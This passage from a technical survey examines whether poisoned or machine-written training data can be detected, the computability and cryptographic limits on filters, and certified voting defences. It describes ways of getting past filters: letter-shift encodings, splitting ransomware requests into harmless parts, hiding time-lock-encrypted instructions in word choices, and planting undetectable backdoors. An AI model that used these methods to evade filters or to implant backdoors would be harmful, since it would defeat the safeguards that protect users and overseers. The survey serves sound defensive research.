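| The trigger | The trigger has a certain form, such as being small | A larger trigger that looks natural, such as a hat |
| The effect of examples on the model | Poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones | Suitably built poisoned examples with correct labels |
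| The features of the clean data | Common features, with more examples than the attacker can plant, are enough for good accuracy | Important features that appear in only a few examples |

The detector proposed by Khaddaj and colleagues assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature is any yes-or-no property of an input, such as whether it contains a hat. Its strength is how much a model's output on inputs with that feature changes when one more example with the feature is added to the training set. A backdoor has to change the model a great deal with a limited number of examples, so an effective trigger should be strong. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that if some natural feature were stronger, it would make a better backdoor than the attacker's trigger, and a defence would have no basis for singling out the trigger.

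To estimate strength, they trained 100,000 image classifiers for each experiment, usually on random halves of CIFAR-10. They compared the models to estimate how much each training picture affects the output for every other picture. They then searched for groups of pictures that reinforce one another and removed the highest-scoring tenth of the dataset, or a fifth in one experiment.

They tested this on eight attacks. Without a defence, accuracy on test pictures that contained the trigger was between 11 and 76 per cent. After the removal it was between 83 and 85 per cent, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. An earlier method, which assumes that training on poisoned examples does not improve the model's performance on clean ones, did slightly better against six of the attacks, but its accuracy in the worst case was only 71 per cent.

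In one experiment, where the attacker had altered 5 per cent of the pictures, the assumption failed at first. The random halves contained so many poisoned pictures that one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was almost zero. The estimates separated poisoned from clean pictures with an AUROC of only 0.61. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad example higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training on random samples of 30 per cent instead of halves raised the AUROC to 0.99. Khaddaj and colleagues could see the failure because they had planted the poison themselves, but a defender who didn't know where it was might well have missed it.

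Every dataset has a strongest feature, so this detector would also flag examples in a dataset that nobody had attacked. It can remove poison, but its alarms are not evidence of an attack. When the attacker had altered 1.5 per cent of the pictures, the detector also discarded clean pictures amounting to at least 8.5 per cent of the dataset. Pichler and colleagues complain that almost all studies of defences test only backdoored models and never report false alarms on clean ones. The detector also depends on training 100,000 models, which is feasible for small classifiers but not for large language models.

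Some methods offer guarantees under explicit assumptions. *RPP* (2026) certifies that it will detect a poisoned example if the trigger's size is within a calculated range. It must estimate one term of the calculation from calibration data, and its measure of size has no direct counterpart for changes to text. A theorem in *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) applies when the defender can calculate how a classifier performs under the attacker's possible triggers and the family of classifiers is not too flexible. With enough data, the defender can then, with high probability, either learn a classifier that resists the backdoor or reject the dataset as corrupted, though a rejection does not identify the bad examples.

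In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) found that a backdoor planted in an image classifier with a few poisoned pictures is hard to detect but easy to repair after training. Using many pictures makes the backdoor harder to repair but easier to detect. With trusted pictures equal to 1 per cent of CIFAR-10 or 2.5 per cent of ImageNet, their defences stopped every attack they tested and reduced accuracy by at most 2 per cent. These results make poisoning less threatening to a defender who can inspect and repair the model, but they do not help anyone who has to certify the data before training.

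### Machine-written filler

Much of the debate about detecting low-quality content concerns text written by language models. Such text is not necessarily bad, but some dataset builders want to keep filler out of their data. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24 per cent of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.

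Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a limit on detection from the total variation distance between human and machine text, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of texts. A detector's recall is the probability of the set it flags under the machine distribution, and its false positive rate is the probability of the same set under the human distribution. Recall can therefore exceed the false positive rate by at most the total variation distance.

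At a distance of 0.1, a detector with a false positive rate of 1 per cent can therefore catch at most 11 per cent of machine text. In a dataset of a billion pages with the 24 per cent share that Visokay and colleagues found, it would leave at least 214 million machine-written pages and throw away 7.6 million human ones. Combining the limits for every possible false positive rate gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

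which is 0.595 at a distance of 0.1. An AUROC of 0.9 requires a distance of at least 0.55.

The bound is a theorem, but its practical importance depends on how large the distance is. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that the distance shrinks as models improve, and they tested this in two ways. Small neural networks that learned artificial three-token sequences came closer to the true distribution as they grew. Larger versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, also came closer to real web text. To make the GPT-2 calculation manageable, they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups. This grouping can lower the measured distance but never raise it, so the true distances may be much larger. Chatbot developers also train their models to answer in a particular manner, so a more capable chatbot does not necessarily write more like the average web page.

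Working detectors provide evidence in the other direction, because a detector's recall minus its false positive rate cannot exceed the distance between human and machine text. Visokay and colleagues ran a commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 pages that Common Crawl had saved before 2022, when the web contained very little machine text, and it flagged two. On a benchmark of non-English machine text, it caught 71 per cent. If both rates held for the same kind of text, the distance for that text would be at least about 0.7. However, the benchmark's machine text came from models of about 2023, and text from newer models may be closer to human writing.

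Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a small distance rules out reliable detection only when the detector has a single text. If the word "however" appears in 45 per cent of human texts and 55 per cent of machine texts, for example, one text gives almost no evidence of its source. In 100 independent texts from one source, the expected count is 45 if the source is human and 55 if it is a machine, with a typical chance variation of 5. A cut-off at 50 is therefore wrong about 16 per cent of the time. With 400 texts, the error falls to about 2 per cent. In general, the number of texts needed grows as 1/TV², so halving the distance quadruples it. In one of the paper's experiments, giving a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97.

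This works well for a social media account with hundreds of posts. It is less useful for a web crawl, where the builder must judge single pages and often doesn't know which pages share an author. Grouping pages by website is an imperfect substitute, because a site may mix human and machine writing, and a spammer can spread pages over many sites.

Editing can also make detection impossible for texts of any length. Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, consider a model whose output an editor partly rewrites, replacing each token with probability ε. They assume that each token depends only on a fixed number of preceding ones. For each human writer, they take the largest ratio of the model's probability for any token to the writer's probability for it, and r is the smallest of these ratios across all writers. Detection is impossible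 if ε is at least 1 − 1/r, because the editor can then imitate one human writer exactly, however long the text is. This requires replacing half of the tokens if r is 2, and a fifth if r is 1.25. If ε is smaller than 1 − 1/r, a suitable test's errors shrink towards zero as the text gets longer. Because r depends on the writer who most resembles the model, a single such person can make detection harder for everyone.

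Researchers still disagree about how pessimistic to be. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) cites work by Ganie that tries to show that "perfect AI detection is mathematically impossible", which is similar to the popular claim about datasets. For single texts, that statement is true but weak, because it means only that some error is unavoidable when a person and a model could both have written the same text. The error rate could still be as low as one in a million.

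Errors on single pages matter less when the goal is only to estimate how common machine text is. Visokay and colleagues made their estimate mainly with an open detector, which they set to a false positive rate of 1 per cent on benchmark texts. On web pages from before 2022, it wrongly flagged 4.5 per cent of English-only pages and 28.5 per cent of pages that mixed English with another language. The false alarms clustered by website, so page templates may have caused many of them. On the non-English benchmark, the detector caught only 36 per cent of machine text. By measuring these error rates and correcting for them across 5.1 million pages, they still estimated the share of affected pages at between 22.9 and 24.4 per cent. The correction applies only to totals, so a dataset builder who wants to remove those pages still has to rely on the detector's result for each one.

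## Proofs from computability and cryptography, and how far they apply to datasets

The detection proofs limit what anyone can infer from samples, even with unlimited computing power, whereas computability theory and cryptography deal with the limits of computation. Computability theory covers questions that no program can answer correctly in every case, however long it runs. Cryptographers build problems that a program could solve eventually but, as far as anyone knows, not in a reasonable time. Researchers have used both fields to prove that certain perfect filters for chatbots cannot exist. These proofs do not automatically apply to training data, because a stored dataset differs from a chatbot's output in ways that affect the proofs.

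### Rice's theorem and chatbot filters

Rice's theorem concerns yes-or-no questions about what programs do, such as whether a program ever deletes a file. If the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every program.

To see why, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program deletes files. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P in a simulation that cannot touch any files, then deletes a file if P finishes. The new program deletes a file exactly when P finishes, so we could use the checker to determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine this for every program. Computer scientists call such questions undecidable.

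The theorem covers only questions about a program's behaviour, so a program can still easily check whether another program's text contains the word "delete". The theorem also rules out only a single method that judges every program correctly, and the behaviour of many individual programs is easy to judge.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues applied the theorem in *LLM Censorship* (2023) to filters that block a chatbot's outputs according to their meaning. Chatbots can write programs, so a filter that blocked exactly the harmful programs would have to solve an undecidable problem. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem "does not technically apply", because real outputs have a maximum length and real computers have limited memory.

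They therefore proved another limit, for texts of bounded length. It rests on the principle that an encoded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the user can decode it. In their example, a user sends "doodqlpdovduhhtxdo", which is "all animals are equal" with each letter shifted three places along the alphabet. The user adds instructions for decoding the message and encoding the reply, so a filter that looks for forbidden sentences finds only scrambled letters.

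Suppose a rule permits some texts and forbids others. Any permitted text stands for a forbidden one in some code. If the model can apply any code, and the filter has no information about which codes the user can decode, the filter must block every permitted text too, so the only consistent rules are to forbid everything or permit everything.

The proof allows very strange codes, such as one that turns "good morning" into a recipe for a bomb. The recipe must already be somewhere in that code. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would need a code that works without knowing the output in advance, such as encryption.

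*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) works out which rules a filter can enforce perfectly on a model that can produce every finite text. A perfect filter stops everything the rule forbids and nothing else. Such a filter exists exactly when the rule is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can determine for every text whether it breaks the rule.

| What the rule forbids | Is it decidable? |
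|---|---|
| Texts that contain a phrase from a fixed list | Yes |
| Programs that perform a harmful action within a set number of steps | Yes, by running them for that long |
| False statements about adding whole numbers | Yes |
| False statements about adding and multiplying whole numbers | No |
| Programs that ever perform a harmful action | No |
| Messages that lead to a harmful action by a recipient who carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory | No |

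If the rule is undecidable, every filter is wrong about infinitely many texts. Those texts may hardly ever occur, so this doesn't determine how often a filter is wrong in practice. Amer and colleagues prove that, for any probability distribution over outputs, a filter can block everything forbidden while keeping the rate of wrongly blocked permitted outputs as low as desired. They also warn that the result about obedient recipients is not a theorem about persuading people.

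Rice's theorem is easy to apply too broadly. In 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues used computability theory to argue that nobody could guarantee control over a superintelligent machine. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, replied that Rice's theorem cannot in general be used to determine whether an arbitrary machine has a trait such as being moral or contained. The theorem is about programs, so it applies even less directly to the cleanliness of a dataset, which is stored text and mostly not programs.

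### Why undecidability does not settle the matter for datasets

Undecidability cannot apply to one finite dataset, because it rules out a single method that is correct for infinitely many possible inputs. For any particular dataset and any precise definition of bad content, either a short program that prints "clean" or one that prints "not clean" gives the correct verdict, but the builder still has to find out which.

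Limiting document length has a similar effect. It makes the number of possible documents finite, so a table with the correct verdict for each one would be a perfect filter. Amer and colleagues prove that a perfect filter exists for every length limit, but that when the rule is undecidable, no algorithm can take any given limit and produce the correct filter for it. The table would also be impractically large, even for texts of only 100 tokens.

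Even a short document can be hard to judge. For example, a web page could contain a few lines of code that search for a counterexample to an unsolved mathematical conjecture and delete files if they find one. If a dataset's rules exclude programs that ever delete files, the builder would have to settle the conjecture to classify that page correctly. But nobody has shown that such cases are common on the web.

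A dataset builder who wants a certificate can also discard good documents along with the bad, because a dataset does not need to include any particular page. Chatbot companies lack this option, since a chatbot that refuses most questions is useless. The theorem of Amer and colleagues rules out filters that make no mistakes in either direction, but not a filter that catches everything bad and also discards some good text.

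The builder of a collection of programs could, for instance, keep only those that come with a machine-checked proof that they never delete files. Rice's theorem does not rule out this approach, though it would exclude many harmless programs that have no such proof. It works because "deletes a file" has an exact definition, and nobody can prove in a comparable way that an essay is not misleading.

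The nearly error-free filter of Amer and colleagues would not help much with prose either. It blocks any text that is not on a list of permitted texts, which covers almost everything the model is likely to produce. Somebody would have to judge every entry correctly. A fresh web crawl consists largely of pages that nobody has judged, so the filter would exclude most of it.

If bad content is defined by its effect on a model, the builder can in principle detect it by experiment. Training ends after a fixed number of steps, so a builder who already suspects a particular trigger can train one model on the dataset and test it. Measuring the effect of each document in a billion by leaving it out would take a billion more training runs, and without a suspected trigger the builder would have to test every possible input. Both of these larger calculations are finite, so they are not undecidable, but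 nobody could carry them out.

### Codes and combinations

The practical difficulty is judging what a text means, what it might encode and what it will cause in training. A page of scrambled letters could stand for anything, but the coding argument of Glukhov and colleagues may not carry over to training, because it depends on a user who brings a secret code to the conversation. In training, the model has only what the training data and the training program provide. If it learns a code from other pages, those pages are also in the dataset, where the builder can examine them.

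Encoded text can still get past a particular filter. A model may learn a common encoding from ordinary examples on the web, and a filter that checks only plain text will then miss encoded content that the model can use. The builder can decode common formats before filtering, but an attacker may then choose a rarer one.

Harmful combinations of harmless-looking parts are harder to deal with. Glukhov and colleagues describe a user who wants ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The user asks for each component in a separate conversation, where it looks harmless, and then assembles them. An attacker could likewise spread material over many web pages that are individually acceptable, and a filter that judges one page at a time would keep them all. A dataset of a billion documents contains about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs and 1.7 × 10²⁶ groups of three, far too many to check.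 In the ransomware example, however, the user already knows how the parts fit together. A model would have to work that out during training, and the proof does not show that it would.

### Hiding instructions from a weaker filter

A filter can also fail because the necessary calculation takes too long. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved this in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* for filters that screen the prompts people send to a model. They assume the filter has much less computing power than the model, since a company with an equally capable and trustworthy filter could use it in place of the model.

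Their main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which its maker can solve quickly but everybody else can solve only through a long calculation. In a toy version, the task is to start with 2 and square it ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 77 each time. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024. The maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11 and, because (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) is 60, can replace 1,024 with its remainder after division by 60, which is 4. The answer is therefore 2⁴, or 16. When the puzzle uses two enormous prime numbers and a huge number of squarings, outsiders know of no comparable shortcut, and extra computers do not help because each squaring needs the result of the one before.

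The attacker uses the answer to a puzzle as a key to encrypt a harmful instruction, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted instruction in an innocent-looking prompt. A text generator makes many random choices, for example between "big" and "large". The attacker makes these choices according to the bits that encode the puzzle and the encrypted instruction. Those bits look random, so the resulting prompts look like the generator's ordinary ones. The model recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish these prompts from innocent ones.

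The theorem proves that at least one model has this weakness, and Ball and colleagues built that model for the purpose. They concede that it "may exhibit contrived behavior", but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often foreshadowed real attacks. They cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which exploited a flaw once regarded as a theoretical curiosity.

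If the model cooperates with the attacker by sharing a secret key, a filter fails unless it can break the encryption, even if it has more computing power than the model. Ball and colleagues also proved a limit for filters that screen outputs, which holds even for filters with more computing power than the model. In that proof, a text counts as harmful if an imaginary judge, which neither the model nor the filter can consult, finds a harmful message hidden in it. The judge represents the text's consequences in the world.

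### What a matching proof for training data would need

These theorems cover prompts and outputs, but part of the argument would carry over easily to training data, because web text is varied enough to hide encrypted messages in the choice of words. The decoding is harder to carry over. Ball and colleagues could design a model that looks for hidden instructions, but an attacker who poisons web pages does not choose the training program. A matching theorem would have to show that ordinary training, which only adjusts a model to predict the next token, can extract the hidden message and change the model accordingly.

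Cryptography makes this harder for the attacker as well as the defender, because training is a feasible calculation done without the attacker's key. If no feasible calculation without the key can distinguish the poisoned pages from clean ones, then a model trained on the poisoned pages must pass every feasible test that does not use the key. Otherwise, training and testing a model would detect the poison. A backdoor could still respond to a trigger that depends on the key, but then one would have to prove that ordinary training can learn such a response from data that look clean.

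The gap in computing power would also need a justification. Builders usually use far less computing power to filter a page than to train on it, which favours the attacker. Unlike a chatbot, however, a builder does not have to respond within seconds, and could use as much computing power for checking as for training. The builder could then solve any time-lock puzzle that training can solve.

Such a theorem would also have to define harm by the behaviour of the finished model. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* offers some evidence against a general barrier to detection. It proves, within its statistical model, that no poisoned item can be exchangeable with clean data, so swapping the two would change the statistics. In experiments, an efficient test also worked on subtle "clean-label" attacks, in which the poisoned examples are correctly labelled. How much clean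 data the test needs is an open question.

### Backdoors planted by the trainer

Cryptographers have built backdoors that are provably undetectable, but in these proofs the attacker trains the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key, which lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor details.

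One version uses a digital signature, a string of numbers that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The company adds a signature check to the classifier. If some digits of an application form a valid signature for the rest, the check overrides the classifier's usual decision and approves the loan. The bank can't produce a valid signature, so it will not find the backdoor by trying out applications. However, someone who examined the classifier's inner workings might notice the check, because this version doesn't try to hide it.

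Another version withstands even that inspection, but it works only for certain simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training leaves unchanged. The company draws these numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. To tell them apart from properly random numbers, the bank would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The company otherwise follows the prescribed training method on the bank's own data, so the backdoor would be there even if the bank had a valid certificate that every training example was clean.

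In the survey behind the popular claim, El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite this work under the heading "Centralized backdoor attacks" to warn about whoever runs the central server, and they recommend building models in a decentralised and verifiable way. The citation does not support the claim that poisoned web pages are impossible to find. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves suggest that data-poisoning strategies "likely fail to be undetectable", since existing defences can find statistical traces of them. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) reports that earlier poisoning attacks had no formal guarantee of evading all efficient detectors.

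According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), the 2022 construction for simple networks lets an outsider without the key manipulate the model at least as effectively as its creator can with it. The 2026 paper presents a much stronger backdoor that remains hidden from someone who can read all the weights. Other researchers have extended undetectable backdoors to language models, but their method relies on a form of program scrambling that the 2026 paper describes as far from practical.

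### What poisoned labels can install

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can only supply poisoned examples cannot install a trigger rule that is as hard to reverse-engineer as a digital signature, if the rule influences training only through labels. A label here is the response paired with an input. The attacker pairs triggers with a chosen response and other inputs with a normal one. The proof allows the attacker to keep the rule secret, but it assumes that the training program is public and that the training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs the backdoor will later operate on.

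The central lemma shows that a backdoor gives a method for learning its trigger rule from examples. The method runs the attacker's training program on a set of labelled examples large enough to install the backdoor, then classifies each new input by whether the resulting model produces the attacker's response. The learned rule makes exactly as many mistakes as the backdoor does. If the backdoor fails on 5 per cent of triggers and fires on 5 per cent of other inputs, the learned rule is wrong 5 per cent of the time.

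A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore run the same program and recover the rule about equally well. If no efficient method can learn a rule from examples, poisoned labels cannot teach it to a model. A secret key does not help the attacker, because the defender can read the key if it is part of the input, and if it is in the model's weights, the model learned it from the labels.

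Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight and added up the results, and the list was a trigger if dividing the sum by 1,024 left a remainder of at least 512. Half of all possible lists were triggers under either rule, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The attacker and the defender each fine-tuned the same base model on the same number of examples, with 10,000 triggers in the largest test.

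| Secret | Attacker's accuracy on training examples | Attacker's accuracy on new inputs | Defender's accuracy on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Sixteen weights | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models memorised most of their training examples but could only guess on new ones, and the defender did no better. This experiment shows only that the usual way of training language models failed on lists of 16 numbers. Another method might succeed.

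In another test, the backdoor fired only if an input contained every phrase in a secret set of one to ten phrases. Kaneko tried six sample sizes between 30 and 10,000 and recorded the smallest at which each side's error fell to 5 per cent. The typical results for attacker and defender were the same or one size apart. The two sides also had similar accuracy on three published attacks. The attacker scored 86 per cent and the defender 84 when the trigger was a sentence structure, 79 and 80 when it was a writing style, and 90 and 88 when it was a statistical pattern in the choice of words.

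The defender in these tests received correctly labelled examples, which someone certifying a web dataset does not have. Any poisoned pages in the dataset are unmarked, and a builder who could mark them could delete them instead. Kaneko treats finding representative triggers as a separate problem and suggests that they could come from deliberate attempts to break the model or from investigations after an attack. Both sources become available only after the model is trained.

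Kaneko also tested a defender who had to find the examples. An existing search method, Piccolo, used the backdoored model to propose likely triggers, and the defender labelled them from the model's responses. This worked as well as having correct labels when the secret set had one or two phrases. With three to eight phrases, the defender needed about three times as many examples. Some runs failed with nine phrases, and most failed with ten. The search was easier than it would be in practice, because it started from the exact response the attacker had chosen.

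The proof does not cover attackers who use a secret key to design the training inputs as well as the labels. This matters for web data, because someone who publishes a page controls all of its text. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that gains cryptographic strength in this way, but the lemma does not rule one out.

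## Guarantees that can be proved despite these limits

Even when a builder cannot show that a dataset is clean, certified training can prove, for one input at a time, that a given number of bad examples could not have changed the model's prediction. The builder has to assume a limit on how many bad examples there are, but nobody has to find them or agree on what makes them bad.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

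The first guarantee against attackers who can add and remove arbitrary training examples came from Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. Their method works for classifiers and has three steps:

1. Run a hash function on every training example. A hash function turns data into a number by a fixed rule, and this number determines which of k parts the example joins.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
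3. Let every model vote on each new input, and return the answer with the most votes.

The hash must depend only on the example itself. If it depended on the example's position in a list, an attacker could insert one item at the top and push every later example into a different part. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part and fix the random choices in advance.

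A poisoned example is in only one part, so it can corrupt at most one model. The proof makes the worst-case assumption that a single poisoned example gives the attacker complete control of that model's vote.

Suppose 1,000 models vote 700 to 300 for answer A over answer B. Each poisoned example can move one vote from A to B, which shrinks A's lead by two, so 200 such moves produce a tie. The result therefore tolerates 200 poisoned examples if a rule fixed in advance gives ties to A, and 199 if it gives them to B. In general, the method tolerates about half the lead, and never more than half the number of models. Editing an existing example counts as two changes, because the old version may leave one part while the new version enters another.

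The calculation works even if the dataset already contains poison. If 150 of its examples are poisoned, removing them would change at most 150 votes. Answer A would still have at least 550 votes, so a clean dataset would have produced the same answer.

The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model learns from only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi measured this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The last column shows how many training images can be added or removed while the vote stays provably correct for half of the test images.

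| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23% | 45% | None |

Digits are easy enough to classify that the combined vote of 3,000 poorly trained models is still accurate. Photographs are harder, and when the training data is split into 1,000 parts, the vote is wrong on more than half of them even without an attack. For comparison, *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* reports 93 per cent accuracy for an ordinary network trained on the whole of CIFAR-10.

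Training many models does not have to take longer than training one. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, split 1.28 million ImageNet pictures into 16 parts and used narrower networks for these smaller parts. Total training time fell from 5.3 hours to 2.9. But every model has to process every new input, so classifying 50,000 pictures took between 78 and 119 seconds instead of about 14.

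### What tolerating 250 documents would demand

The builder needs a winning lead of about 500 votes to guarantee an answer against 250 added documents, the number that was enough for a backdoor in training experiments. Even if the models always agreed, the builder would need about 500 of them, and each would learn from only two million documents in a dataset of one billion, or 0.2 per cent. If a typical vote were split 70 to 30, the builder would need about 1,250 models, each trained on 800,000 documents, and would have to run all of them for every token of every reply.

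A cleverer method may not do much better than voting. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose that if the best possible learner needs n clean examples for a task, no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples in a dataset of N, because a random sample of n examples would then contain about one poisoned example on average. They proved this in several simple settings, but the general case remains a conjecture. If it is right, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the individual models learn as efficiently as possible.

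For one billion documents and 250 poisoned ones, N/n is 250 when n is four million. Any defence would therefore work only for tasks that a model can learn from roughly four million documents or fewer. Many broad language skills may meet this condition, but obscure facts do not. If 100 honest pages in the billion discuss some accounting program, a model needs about ten million documents to see one of them on average. N/n is then 100, the number of honest pages on the subject. One of the cases Wang and colleagues proved, a pure memorisation task, follows this pattern.

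The vote fails on such facts because a hundred pages can reach at most 100 of the 500 models, so at least 400 of the votes come from models that were not trained on any of them. Because real datasets contain many such rare but important features, Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that voting can stay competitively accurate only if it certifies against a limited number of poisoned examples.

Two methods make better use of the same data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example in several models, according to a fixed pattern, and proves a stronger guarantee. The other method is to help each model learn from fewer examples. Wang and colleagues trained the models on suitably altered copies of each picture as well as the originals. This doubled the number of poisoned examples that the vote tolerated on CIFAR-10 and tripled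 it on a set of German traffic signs, with no loss of accuracy. These gains are useful, but language-model pretraining would need much larger ones.

A builder could also hash the name of the website instead of the text. All pages from one site would then go to the same model, so the guarantee would cover 250 hostile websites with any number of pages each. Wang and Feizi describe a variant that splits the data by date, which protects against attacks shorter than a certain duration. Neither variant stops an attacker who posts comments on thousands of honest sites over several years.

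Voting gives no protection against a falsehood that is already common. Suppose most pages about a herbal remedy repeat the same false claim. The hash spreads those pages over all the parts, so nearly every model learns the claim and the vote is close to unanimous. The false answer receives almost the strongest certificate the method can give. The certificate is correct, because a few hundred documents could not have changed the answer.

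### Certificates for language models

The loss of accuracy is much smaller when the models share a starting point that the attacker cannot alter. Levine and Feizi tested this with an attacker who could change the labels of the training pictures but not the pictures themselves. Every model could then learn general visual features from all the pictures and use its own part of the data only for the labels. With 1,000 parts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89 per cent instead of 45 per cent, and for half of the test images the vote tolerated 392 changed labels.

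Language models offer a similar division, because builders usually pretrain a model on web text and then fine-tune it (train it further) on a much smaller collection. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) splits only the fine-tuning data. It also adapts the guarantee to generated text, where each token depends on the ones before it, so a certificate for the tenth token no longer holds if an attacker can change the second. The models therefore vote on each token before any of them continues, and the guarantee for the whole text is only as strong as the guarantee for its least secure token.

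Requiring every token to stay the same is also stricter than most users need, since a reply can change its opening words and remain harmless. Ghitu and Wicker call this strict guarantee stability, and add a weaker one, validity, which rules out a particular harmful output. Suppose 500 models vote for one harmless word, 490 for another and 10 for a harmful one. Changing five votes ties the two harmless words, so stability is poor. To make the harmful word win, the attacker must move votes to it from both harmless words until it passes them, which takes 324 changes.

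In their largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model to choose and call software tools. They divided 50,000 examples into 500 parts of 100. In the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5 per cent, to turn the model's call into a different valid one. The theoretical maximum was 250. The vote picked the right tool 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the model before fine-tuning, but a certificate can protect a wrong choice just as well as a right one. On a single graphics processor, a reply took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the models in parallel would remove the delay but require much more hardware.

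Guarantees for free-form replies were much shorter. Ghitu and Wicker divided a collection of human preferences between pairs of chatbot replies into 20 parts and trained three models this way. With the standard vote, one poisoned example left an average of about six tokens provably unchanged, and nine poisoned examples left less than one. The guarantee against continuing with a given unsafe reply lasted 20 to 25 tokens with one poisoned example and 8 or 9 tokens with nine.

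Voting also helped where no certificate applied. When an attacker manipulated 10 per cent of the preference data, far more than 20 models can provably withstand, voting cut the attack's success rate from 49 to 6 per cent in the case where a single model was most vulnerable.

None of these guarantees covers pretraining. All 500 tool-calling models started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor acquired from web text would be present in all of them, and they could all vote for the attacker's chosen output. The guarantee covers the 50,000 fine-tuning examples and assumes that the much larger pretraining dataset is clean.

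Ghitu and Wicker also list backdoors with triggers as an open problem. For classifiers, Wang and Feizi say that voting does cover inputs with a trigger, as long as the trigger would not fool a model trained on clean data. But each certificate applies to only one input, so a builder who certifies 10,000 ordinary prompts learns nothing about a prompt that contains an unknown trigger. The builder would have to count the votes again when somebody sends that prompt.

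Other methods certify a single model, so they don't require running hundreds. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) calculates limits on the parameters that training could reach if an attacker had changed the data, including arbitrary changes to a small number of examples. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) presents an exact version for standard training, which certifies a result whenever no permitted attack could change it. Both methods have to account for every dataset the attacker could have produced, and they need much more computation as models and training runs grow.

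Differential privacy already provides one kind of guarantee for pretraining. It limits how much any single example can influence the finished model, usually by adding random noise during training. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter language model pretrained entirely with this method. The method is intended to stop the model from revealing individual training examples, but it also limits the influence of a poisoned one. In the usual definition, adding or removing one example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance for failure. For 250 examples, the factor grows to e^(250ε). With ε equal to 1, that is about 10¹⁰⁸, which is too large to provide any useful limit. Reducing ε to 0.01 would lower the factor to about 12, but a smaller ε requires more noise or more data, and privately trained models already perform worse than ordinary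 ones.

### Bounds on the damage that gets past a filter

Before anyone had certified individual answers, researchers tried to calculate how much harm could get past a filter. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) studied a defender who discards outliers and then trains a simple classifier on the remaining data. Testing this defence against known attacks cannot rule out a more damaging one, so they calculated an approximate upper limit on the damage any attack could do.

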